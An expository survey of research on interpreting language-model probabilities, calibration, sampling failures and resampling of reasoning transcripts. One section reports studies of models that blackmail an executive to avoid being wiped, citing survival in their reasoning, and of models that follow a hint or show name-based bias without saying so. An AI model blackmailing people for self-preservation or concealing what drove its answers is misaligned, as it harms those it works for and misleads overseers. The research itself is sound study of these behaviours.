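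One workaround is to insert an empty reasoning phase and read the probabilities after it. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) did this to predict the type of reply from its first token. On a multiple-choice test, the method would measure the model without its reasoning. With reasoning, the probability of each answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning the model might write, and the practical way to estimate it is to sample replies. If 40 of 50 replies choose B, the estimate for B is 80%, with a standard error of about 6 points.

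Scoring written answers introduces its own errors, because a program has to find the answer in the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes three rules for extracting the final number from the same set of Qwen3-8B's solutions to school mathematics problems. The scores were 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%, and the lowest came from a rule that sometimes picked up an intermediate result. A length limit can lower scores even more. When the same model reasoned first and had to stop after 256 tokens, every reply ended before the answer, and its accuracy was 8.4%.

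Probabilities require no such extraction, and they give more information than a single written answer. If training raises the probability of the right letter from 0.10 to 0.40 while a wrong one stays at 0.45, the greedy answer remains wrong even though the model has improved. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses probabilities to compare models with groups of people who disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. However, it divides each letter's logit by the sum of the logits instead of using softmax. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 would become 0.75, 0.25 and 0, although sampling among those three letters would produce the first about 98% of the time. The results therefore describe the model's scores rather than how often it would give each answer.

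Many commercial models don't offer the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, could get probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but none from Claude 3.5 or Gemini Flash 2.0. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore scores open models by length-corrected probability and closed ones by written answer, so any gap between the two groups may come partly from the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) avoids this mismatch by scoring every model on the letter it writes.

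## What a model's probability for a coin toss means

Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer gives the probability that a model will write that answer, but people often read the total as the probability that the answer is true. Wagner and Abend questioned this reading in their 2025 paper and developed the argument in *Express Your Doubts* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Their main example is a biased coin.

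Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone gives a model a text that describes the coin and ends with "The coin landed on", and the model assigns a probability to "heads". That probability could stand for how often people write "heads" in such texts, how often the coin lands heads, or the best single guess about one toss.

Wagner and Abend define a term for each. The source distribution generated the training data, here the reports people write about coins. The target distribution is the one somebody wants to know, here the coin's own probabilities, and it can differ from the source distribution. Response prediction is the task of returning a single output for each input, usually with the aim of being wrong as rarely as possible. The 80% in the table is invented.

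| What the number stands for | Term | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| How often texts report heads | Source distribution | 80% |
| How often the coin lands heads | Target distribution | 70% |
| The best single guess | Response prediction | 100% |

The source and target distributions would match if every text came from a witness who always reported the toss correctly. But writers leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow ones. They also cite evidence that models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

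### Guessing and matching

Someone who guesses heads with probability q is right with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model guesses heads with probability q, its guesses are right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which rises steadily with q. Guessing heads 70% of the time gives 58% accuracy (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always guessing heads gives 70%. If 70% of the training texts report heads, the average pretraining loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7 rather than q = 1.

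| Probability given to heads | Guesses that are right | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.765 |
| 1 | 70% | infinite |

A model should reproduce the coin's distribution if it is trained to predict honest reports of the tosses, but not if it is trained to be right.

Wagner and Abend use this distinction to criticize Hu and Levy's expectation that a perfect model would give "are" the same probability after "The keys to the cabinet" as after a question about the most likely next word. They argue that the first probability should match how often "are" comes next in text, while the second should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. This is a good objection to expecting equal probabilities, but it doesn't explain why the questions led to more wrong choices between grammatical and ungrammatical options, because moving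 probability to the most common option keeps it ranked first.

### What each stage of training fits

Pretraining fits the probabilities to existing text, so its source distribution is whatever people wrote. Instruction tuning, the next stage, usually applies the same loss to a smaller collection of requests and chosen responses, so its source distribution is the distribution of those responses. If every chosen response to "Which side will the coin land on?" is "heads", the loss is lowest when "heads" has a probability of 1, even though the coin has not changed.

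Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses that earn higher rewards, and the average reward is highest when the best response has all the probability. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which often weakens this effect only slightly. In the coin example, guessing heads earns an average reward of 0.7 and guessing tails 0.3. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the earlier model, the average reward minus the penalty is highest when the odds of heads are multiplied by e^(0.4/β). With β at 0.1, a model that started with a 70% probability of heads would end at about 99%.

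### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. It should be right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this on open-ended questions in mathematics and general knowledge. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

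Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of the smallest ones, which got far fewer questions right. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining loss. If a model gives its most probable answer 70% on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average loss by about 0.02 nats. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the network can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

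Researchers tested whether models could predict their own answers before writing them by training a small add-on to make the prediction. The models for which it worked well were also better calibrated. A model often can't make this prediction when it reasons step by step, because its final answer depends on working it hasn't yet written. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

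Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised instruction tuning was fairly well calibrated. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies made the calibration much worse. This training doesn't use the pretraining loss, so the explanation for calibration no longer applies.

In the newest comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense took the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU questions and sorted them into ten bands of confidence. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each band, averaged across bands and weighted by band size. The tuned models in the table used their normal chat format.

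| Model | Error before tuning (points) | Error after tuning (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

The average error rose by 15.8 points. Tuning caused 13.1 points of this, and the chat format added the rest. All six models also became more accurate, as Wagner and Abend's account would predict for models that moved from matching text towards giving their best guess. They call the usual diagnosis of a calibration failure "a category error", because a good guesser's probabilities were never meant to match its chance of being right. But the change was far from complete. Llama 3.1 70B moved only about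 five points, so its probabilities still contained much information about which answers were likely to be right.

### Models asked to toss coins

A request for a random draw has no best guess, so Wagner and Abend's defence of concentrated probabilities doesn't apply. A model can satisfy the request over many runs only by matching the requested distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B but still didn't mix the two. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30.

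When no distribution was stated, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of requests for a random number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin tosses. With 42 forbidden, it picked 37 in 52% of requests. According to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), earlier research found that models reproduce and often exaggerate human biases in coin tossing, and that letting a model write and run a program can help.

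The decoding rule supplies a random number at every step, so a deterministic network can choose A 70% of the time by giving it a probability of 0.7. Jang and colleagues found that in some of their tasks the top token's logit was more than 14 above the second token's, which makes the second token about a million times less likely. A 70/30 split needs a difference of only 0.85 (the logarithm of 0.7/0.3), so the temperature would have to be about 17, which is above OpenAI's limit of 2.

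To see where the problem arises, Jang and colleagues followed OLMo 2, an open model, through its training. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A model that always says heads for the 70/30 coin has a distance of 0.30. Across five tasks, the average was:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance from the requested distribution |
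|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| Training on preferred replies | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 0.442 |

More training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens for programming had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned one. Tuning didn't make results worse on every task. On the 70/30 task, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.15 to 0.02, though its average over the five tasks got worse. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three that Jang and colleagues compared failed on both of the harder tasks with five options. Tuning can also help a model keep to the given options. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that tuning raised the total probability of the valid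 options in almost every model tested.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities models gave each digit when asked for a random one from 0 to 9. The base version of OLMo 3 gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. The version trained to reason, with its reasoning switched off, gave 69.4% to the digit 3 and 15.5% to 7. Neither letting models reason first nor changing the temperature, top-k or top-p corrected the draws. However, the strongest models could convert random numbers supplied by the experimenters into draws from a requested distribution.

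A predictable choice can do practical harm. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal chances. If the choice were fair, an attacker who targeted one server would escape inspection 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker who had watched its choices and targeted the server it inspected least would escape 99.9% of the time.

Researchers who use models to simulate opinion surveys face the same problem. They describe a person by traits such as age, income and party, then ask the model to answer as that person would. If 60% of people with a certain profile agree with a statement and the model always gives the most likely answer, the simulated survey will show 100% agreement among them. In Jang and colleagues' test on real survey questions, 57% of the combinations of profile and question produced the same answer in all 50 runs.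 The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking GPT-4o once for the whole population's distribution reduced this distance to 0.22. For simulations that need separate answers, changing the wording and the order of the options between runs reduced it from 0.46 to 0.36.

### Training a model to match a stated distribution

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to correct the probabilities directly. The small model they used, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave heads a probability of 0.678 for a coin that should land heads once in 200 tosses.

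They started with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares responses to the same prompt. A single toss can't be scored as right or wrong, since both sides are allowed. Scoring the whole group by how well it matches the coin's probabilities doesn't help either, because every response would get the same score, and GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves zero.

Arabi and colleagues therefore reward each response for producing an outcome that the rest of the group produced too rarely. For response i with outcome x, the reward is

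A = 2(q(x) − p(x))

where q(x) is the requested probability and p(x) is the share of the other responses with the same outcome. Suppose a group of 11 tosses of the 70/30 coin has nine heads and two tails. For each head, eight of the other ten responses are heads, so the reward is 2(0.7 − 0.8) = −0.2. For each tail, one of the other ten is a tail, so the reward is 2(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. Training then makes tails more probable. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the average, these rewards push the model on average straight down the slope of the squared distance between its distribution and the requested one.

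After training, the model's probability of heads for a coin that lands heads once in 200 tosses fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is about eight times the correct value. The table shows results for five kinds of distribution that the model hadn't seen in training. The error is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. IFEval tests how well the model follows instructions.

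| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each distribution | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the correct probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Arabi and colleagues' method | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The method removed only about a third of the error on these new distributions, compared with 79% on most of those used in training. It removed at least 80% of the error on opinion questions that stated the percentages, but the MMLU score fell by about two points. The results show that whether later training concentrates the probabilities depends on what the reward measures.

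### Written, computed and sampled probabilities

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four measures of a model's confidence: the probability calculated from the logits, the share of repeated samples that give a particular answer, a percentage the model writes, and a phrase such as "probably".

The computed and sampled figures describe the same distribution. Over many samples they agree if the answer is a single token and the decoding rule doesn't change the probabilities. They can differ if the answer is longer, the decoding rule changes them, or the model reasons first.

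When a model writes a percentage, that text comes from its distribution after a different prompt from the one that asks for a toss. A model that writes "70%" therefore does not necessarily give heads a probability of 0.7. GPT-4o's samples and logits both pointed to A almost every time, while its description gave 70%. A model's descriptions can also conflict with each other. Arabi and colleagues' small model usually named the right type of distribution and its settings, but the lists of probabilities it wrote were as inaccurate as its draws.

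In one analysis in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an answer's token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence the model then wrote. That is too little for the written number to be a simple readout of the token probabilities.

Studies disagree about whether a model's written percentage or its computed probability is the better guide to whether an answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about each of a question's four options in turn. For tuned models in chat format, written percentages had an average calibration error of 61 points, while the computed probability of "true" when asked whether the option was correct had an error of 29 points. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that wrote 85% for all of them would be off by 60 points. The written percentages were also 18 points higher on average when the prompt presented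 an option as the model's own answer than when it presented the same option as the user's.

A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues found that models' written confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that this ranking can reverse depending on how the two are compared, even for the same answers.

### Whether token probabilities can serve as beliefs about the world

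Wagner and Abend argue that reading token probabilities as beliefs confuses what people write with what is true, and a model's choice of answer with a report of its uncertainty. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% said the Earth was flat. A model that matched this distribution would give that answer a probability of 10% because that is the share of Americans who gave it, and it would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, with no sign of doubt.

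They recommend asking the model to write the probabilities, which they call second-order prediction. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible should always guess heads, but one who has to state a probability should write 70%. The Brier score measures the accuracy of that probability as the squared difference between it and the result, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Writing 70% gives an average score of 0.21 and writing 100% gives 0.30, where lower is better. Training could therefore reward accurate uncertainty without asking the model to guess at random. A program can also use the written probabilities to make a random draw.

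The abstract of *Express Your Doubts* on the conference website calls this "the only theoretically sound method", while the abstract of the full paper calls it "a" sound method. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because Nakkiran and colleagues had already shown that the frequencies of a base model's answers can be good estimates of its chance of being right. Wagner and Abend's theory can accommodate these results. The prompts in those tests contained five solved examples, much like a quiz followed by its answer key, and such a text is like a report from a witness who saw the toss and described it correctly. If the training texts usually give the right answer after a question, a model that predicts the texts well will also be calibrated about the answers, although it could still be wrong about the colour of bananas.

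Tuned models keep some of this information. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, studied 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its top option was badly calibrated, but in models that did well on the questions, it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A system could therefore decline questions where this probability falls below a cut-off chosen using a small set of labelled examples. This can work even if answers at 0.95 aren't right 95% of the time, as long as they are right more often than answers at 0.80.

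Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities current models write in their answers are often poorly calibrated. They think better models could overcome this, but that succeeding at giving the best answer makes a model's token probabilities misleading. This is a strong argument about what to train for. Someone using an existing model would still need to test whether to trust its written probabilities or its token probabilities, and the result can differ between a base model and its tuned version.

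Good calibration wouldn't show that a model has beliefs either, since a table of past rainfall can give well-calibrated forecasts and has no beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have them, the attributions could be generally false because the experimental methods may not detect them.

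## One reasoning transcript among many possible ones

People quote a reasoning model's written reasoning as evidence of how it reached its decision. In one test scenario, a model playing a company's AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning may include a sentence like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader may well conclude that the model blackmailed the executive to save itself.

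The model did write the sentence in that run, but the transcript is one sample from the string distribution. In another run from the same prompt, the model might make the threat without mentioning survival, or mention survival and then send a polite appeal. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a single transcript can't show which sentences caused a decision, because a sentence's effect depends on what would have happened without it.

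### Cutting a transcript and continuing it

To resample a finished transcript, researchers cut it just before a sentence, have the model write perhaps 100 new continuations, and count how often each final answer appears. They then cut it just after the sentence and do the same. The difference between the two sets of counts estimates how much the sentence changed the distribution of final answers.

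Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 61 of 100 continuations sampled from just before a sentence in its reasoning, and in 85 of 100 sampled from just after it. The sentence seems to have raised the chance of a right answer by 24 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points.

That estimate may be too low, because some of the continuations sampled from just before the sentence make the same point in other words. Suppose 60 of the 100 do, and 51 of those reach the right answer, while only 10 of the other 40 do. The model then succeeds 85% of the time when it makes the point and 25% of the time when it doesn't, a difference of 60 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) therefore compares a sentence only with replacements that have a different meaning. It measures the effect as the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers, so a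 switch from one wrong answer to another also counts.

### Single tokens that change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses at every token. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and had the model write one response to each question. At every position in a response, they considered up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 continuations from each token. This took about a million tokens per question.

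In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was the right one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on that day in a different year. By the end of the response, the model gave its answer a probability of nearly 100%, compared with about 40% at the start, so someone who checked only the last token would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

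Bigelow and colleagues call such positions forking tokens. Some were less obvious than a name. In one word problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add a detail the solution didn't need. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% of responses to MMLU, 27% to school mathematics, 7% to short stories and none to a simple coin-flip puzzle.

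Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a sampled response would contain no token that led to very different outcomes. The averages for the seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%. The coin-flip puzzle averaged only 20%, even though the other test had found no abrupt changes there. Many small chances can add up over a response, but part of the result may be noise. They weighted each of the 30 continuations by its probability, although more probable texts already turn up more often in a sample. This counts the probability twice, much like sharpening the string distribution with α = 2, so a few highly probable continuations can decide the result.

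Looking for a spread-out next-token distribution takes less computation than looking for a fork, but a spread-out distribution doesn't always mean there is a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model dividing probability between "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to the same answer. Finding this out requires continuing from both tokens, since the next-token probabilities alone don't show where each choice leads. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to decide where to start new branches, found that 83% of its forks on a set of contest problems fell within or just after a key step, such as the middle of an equation. The most common forking tokens were variables, digits and operators.

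### Sentences that change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues worked with whole sentences, which are easier to interpret than tokens. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations per sentence, a solution of average length requires over 14,000 continuations.

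One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three. From the sixth sentence to the twelfth, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. The thirteenth sentence was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits.

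The sentence that set up the conversion mattered more than the arithmetic after it, because the model usually did the arithmetic correctly once it had written that sentence. Across the 20 solutions, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had larger effects than those in which it recalled facts or calculated. The model solved each of the ten problems only some of the time, so the effects would probably be smaller on problems it always solves.

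An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, the thirteenth sentence seems useless, because the model can't yet give the answer. This method measures what the model can answer from the reasoning it has already written, whereas resampling also counts the reasoning it would go on to write.

In a larger study, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 responses to 180 mathematics problems from each of three small Qwen3 models, with 50 continuations after every step. In the smallest model's responses, only about 2% of the steps changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than ten percentage points, and these steps were hard to identify from the text. In one response, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change the chance of its final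 answer. When it later wrote that it might have made an error in the coordinates of a point, that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues trained other models to find the important steps by reading. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better models rated highest, more than half were important in responses with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% were in responses with right answers. People may have similar trouble picking out the decisive insight in a correct solution, though the study didn't test them.

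With its reasoning mode on, the smallest model had a better than even chance of success at every step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins." This doesn't follow, because the chance of success at the first step depends on what the model would write afterwards. A student who reliably gets long division right has a high chance of success before starting, but still has to do the division. Du and colleagues themselves note that a step can be logically necessary even if it doesn't change the chance of success.

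In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to find when a model settles on its answer, leaving out problems it could solve without reasoning. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the end. This jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Google's gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they have little or no effect on the answer, though they often contain phrases that sound like doubt or checking.

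To test this in gpt-oss-20b, they altered some of the numbers in the working and made the model answer again.

| Numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the jump | Same answer after changes following it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later steps clearly mattered less, but altering half their numbers still changed the answer 28% of the time. The comparison was also biased towards finding that later steps matter less. When the researchers altered the numbers before the jump, they removed everything after it, so the model had no later working to help it recover. They left the earlier numbers intact when they altered the later ones.

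Different transcripts can still have a lot in common. Scalena and colleagues recorded the answers that gpt-oss-20b temporarily favoured before settling on a final one. For a typical pair of runs on the same problem, 71% of the temporary answers that appeared in either run appeared in both. One transcript may therefore show fairly well which possibilities a model tends to consider, even if it doesn't reliably show which sentence decided the result.

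### Stated motives and unstated influences

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to the blackmail scenario. They took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Removing a sentence once often doesn't remove its idea, because the model may make the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the transcript, and counted the rounds this took. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same problem with altering single steps, since the models could recover the answer from other steps.

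In all four models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them barely changed the outcomes. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, roughly equivalent to moving a 50% probability by two to four percentage points. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

This is good evidence against the claim that the survival sentence caused the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt and could have pushed the model towards blackmail whether or not it wrote about survival. Macar and colleagues also say their result isn't definitive, since a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

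Inserting a sentence can also be misleading. When the researchers added a sentence they had written themselves, such as an expression of doubt, it had no effect on the model's next few words in 24.5% of blackmail cases. When they sampled continuations until the model produced such a sentence itself, that share fell to 11.4%, and the sentence had a much larger effect on the final decision. A sentence the researchers wrote may be so improbable at that point that the model continues as if it weren't there or contradicts it.

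Resampling can also detect an influence that no transcript mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 transcripts in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each transcript into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue it 100 times. The more of the transcript they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so no single false step explained it. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

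Du and colleagues left a similar cue in the prompt while resampling and found that the answer was often nearly fixed from the start. With the cue, only 15% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with 58% without it. The two results are compatible because a cue in the prompt keeps affecting every continuation, while a transcript copied to a new prompt carries only the effect the cue has already had on the text.

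In their last experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. They kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning, so a reader couldn't detect bias from one transcript. The researchers generated 500 transcripts for each version of eight applications and grouped similar sentences. For example, sentences that called the candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. The groups that appeared more often for one kind of name tended to have effects in the direction of the known bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight applications.

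### Reading many outputs at once

Few people who use language models generate hundreds of continuations, but some compare several outputs. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use models for tasks without a single right answer. These researchers often read five to ten outputs to get an impression of a prompt. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. Another, who had compared two models, said that an output from one could often have come from the other. The researchers found long lists of outputs tiring to read and had no agreed way to measure how much texts differ. For example, it is unclear whether stories are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido but have different plots.

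Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that combines many outputs into one diagram. Words that several outputs share become a single point, and each output is a line through the points, so the lines separate where the outputs differ and rejoin where they agree. When the researchers asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, the diagram showed many phrasings that all named Zeus.

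They compared the diagram with a plain list in three online experiments. With the diagram, people were 12 percentage points more accurate at judging which of two sets of outputs was more diverse. With the list, they were about 6 points more accurate on questions about a single set of 20 outputs and 10 points more accurate on those about differences between two sets. The experimenters counted the set generated at the higher temperature as more diverse. As the Zeus example shows, a higher temperature can vary the wording without varying the answer, so the diagram's advantage may be in judging variety of wording.

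### How a chosen token affects what follows

Resampling shows what a model could have written, but each run produces only one continuation. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, make the strongest case for focusing on the tokens the model actually wrote. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word, then forgets anything they worked out but didn't write down.

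Each step of generation is like one of these intervals, and the text so far is the whiteboard. Software usually stores the network's hidden states for earlier positions to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. An ordinary transformer carries nothing else from one step to the next.

After GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia", all its later distributions depended on that token. The network could still use the hidden state from just before it, which had also given "Robin" a substantial probability. But that state depends only on the earlier text, so it would have been the same if a person had typed "Mia". The rest of the response was about Mia Sara because "Mia" was picked, and the distribution it was picked from adds nothing to that explanation.

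The tokens may not explain the model's reasoning. Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so its working would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Both programs get the right answer, but anyone who read the second one's working literally would misunderstand it. A reasoning model might likewise use a phrase such as "I need to reconsider" in a sense other than the ordinary one. Researchers can measure the effect of such a phrase by resampling, without assuming how the model uses it.

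### Secret objects and planned rhymes

If only the text carries over, a model may be unable to keep a choice that it hasn't written down. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A chatbot playing the first role says that it has thought of an object, but according to Shanahan and colleagues, it hasn't chosen one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects it could still name. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

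This is a thought experiment, but a small test using the number-guessing game Bulls and Cows suggests the same conclusion. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports five games in which ChatGPT had to choose a secret number and score the user's guesses. Each time, it said it had picked one. When the user asked for the number at the end, ChatGPT made one up in four games and in the fifth said it had forgotten.

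If a chatbot names different objects after the same conversation, no single object was fixed in advance. Naming the same object every time is weaker evidence that it had chosen one in advance. GPT-4o tends strongly to pick the number 7, so it would appear to have chosen 7 in advance even if it computed the number only at the end.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports evidence that a model can prepare a word before writing it. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its hidden states contained patterns linked to "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the line ended in "habit" instead.

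Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say, while models "truly decide what to say next on the fly." The rhyme result counts against this description of models, since a network that picks one token at a time can still prepare later ones. But the evidence covers a single line of verse, and the hidden states contained more than one candidate. It doesn't show that the model had ruled out the alternatives, or that it could keep to a choice through a game of twenty questions.

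The two results are compatible because the network computes its plan from the text. At every later word, it can use the hidden state from the end of the first line, which is the same each time. A chatbot could hold a secret object in the same way, but since that state depends only on the text, the object would be the same in every game with the same wording. A person given the same instructions can think of a teapot one day and a giraffe the next. For a model to choose at random, the randomness has to come from a sampled token.

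Shanahan and colleagues mention a simple solution in which the model writes the object in text the user can't see. A reasoning model can do this in its hidden reasoning, as long as the system keeps that reasoning for the rest of the game. The object is then recorded in ordinary tokens that every later answer can depend on.

### Reasoning without picking tokens

Some experimental models reason without choosing a token at each step, which helps test what the choice contributes. In Soft Thinking, published by Zhen Zhang and colleagues in 2025, the model's next input is an average of the token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If "Robin" has a probability of 0.6 and "Mia" 0.4, the next input is six-tenths of the first vector plus four-tenths of the second. The method needs no further training. Zhang and colleagues reported gains of up to 2.5 percentage points on mathematics and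 coding tests, with up to 22% fewer tokens. But in Zhuang and colleagues' tests, feeding back the distribution alone usually lowered scores.

Existing models were trained on text made of single tokens, so they could perform worse with mixtures simply because they weren't trained on them. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, avoids this objection by training the model to take its last hidden state directly as the next input. The training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with these states. Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2.

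| Task | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Finding a path through a network of logical statements (ProsQA) | 77.5% | 97.0% |

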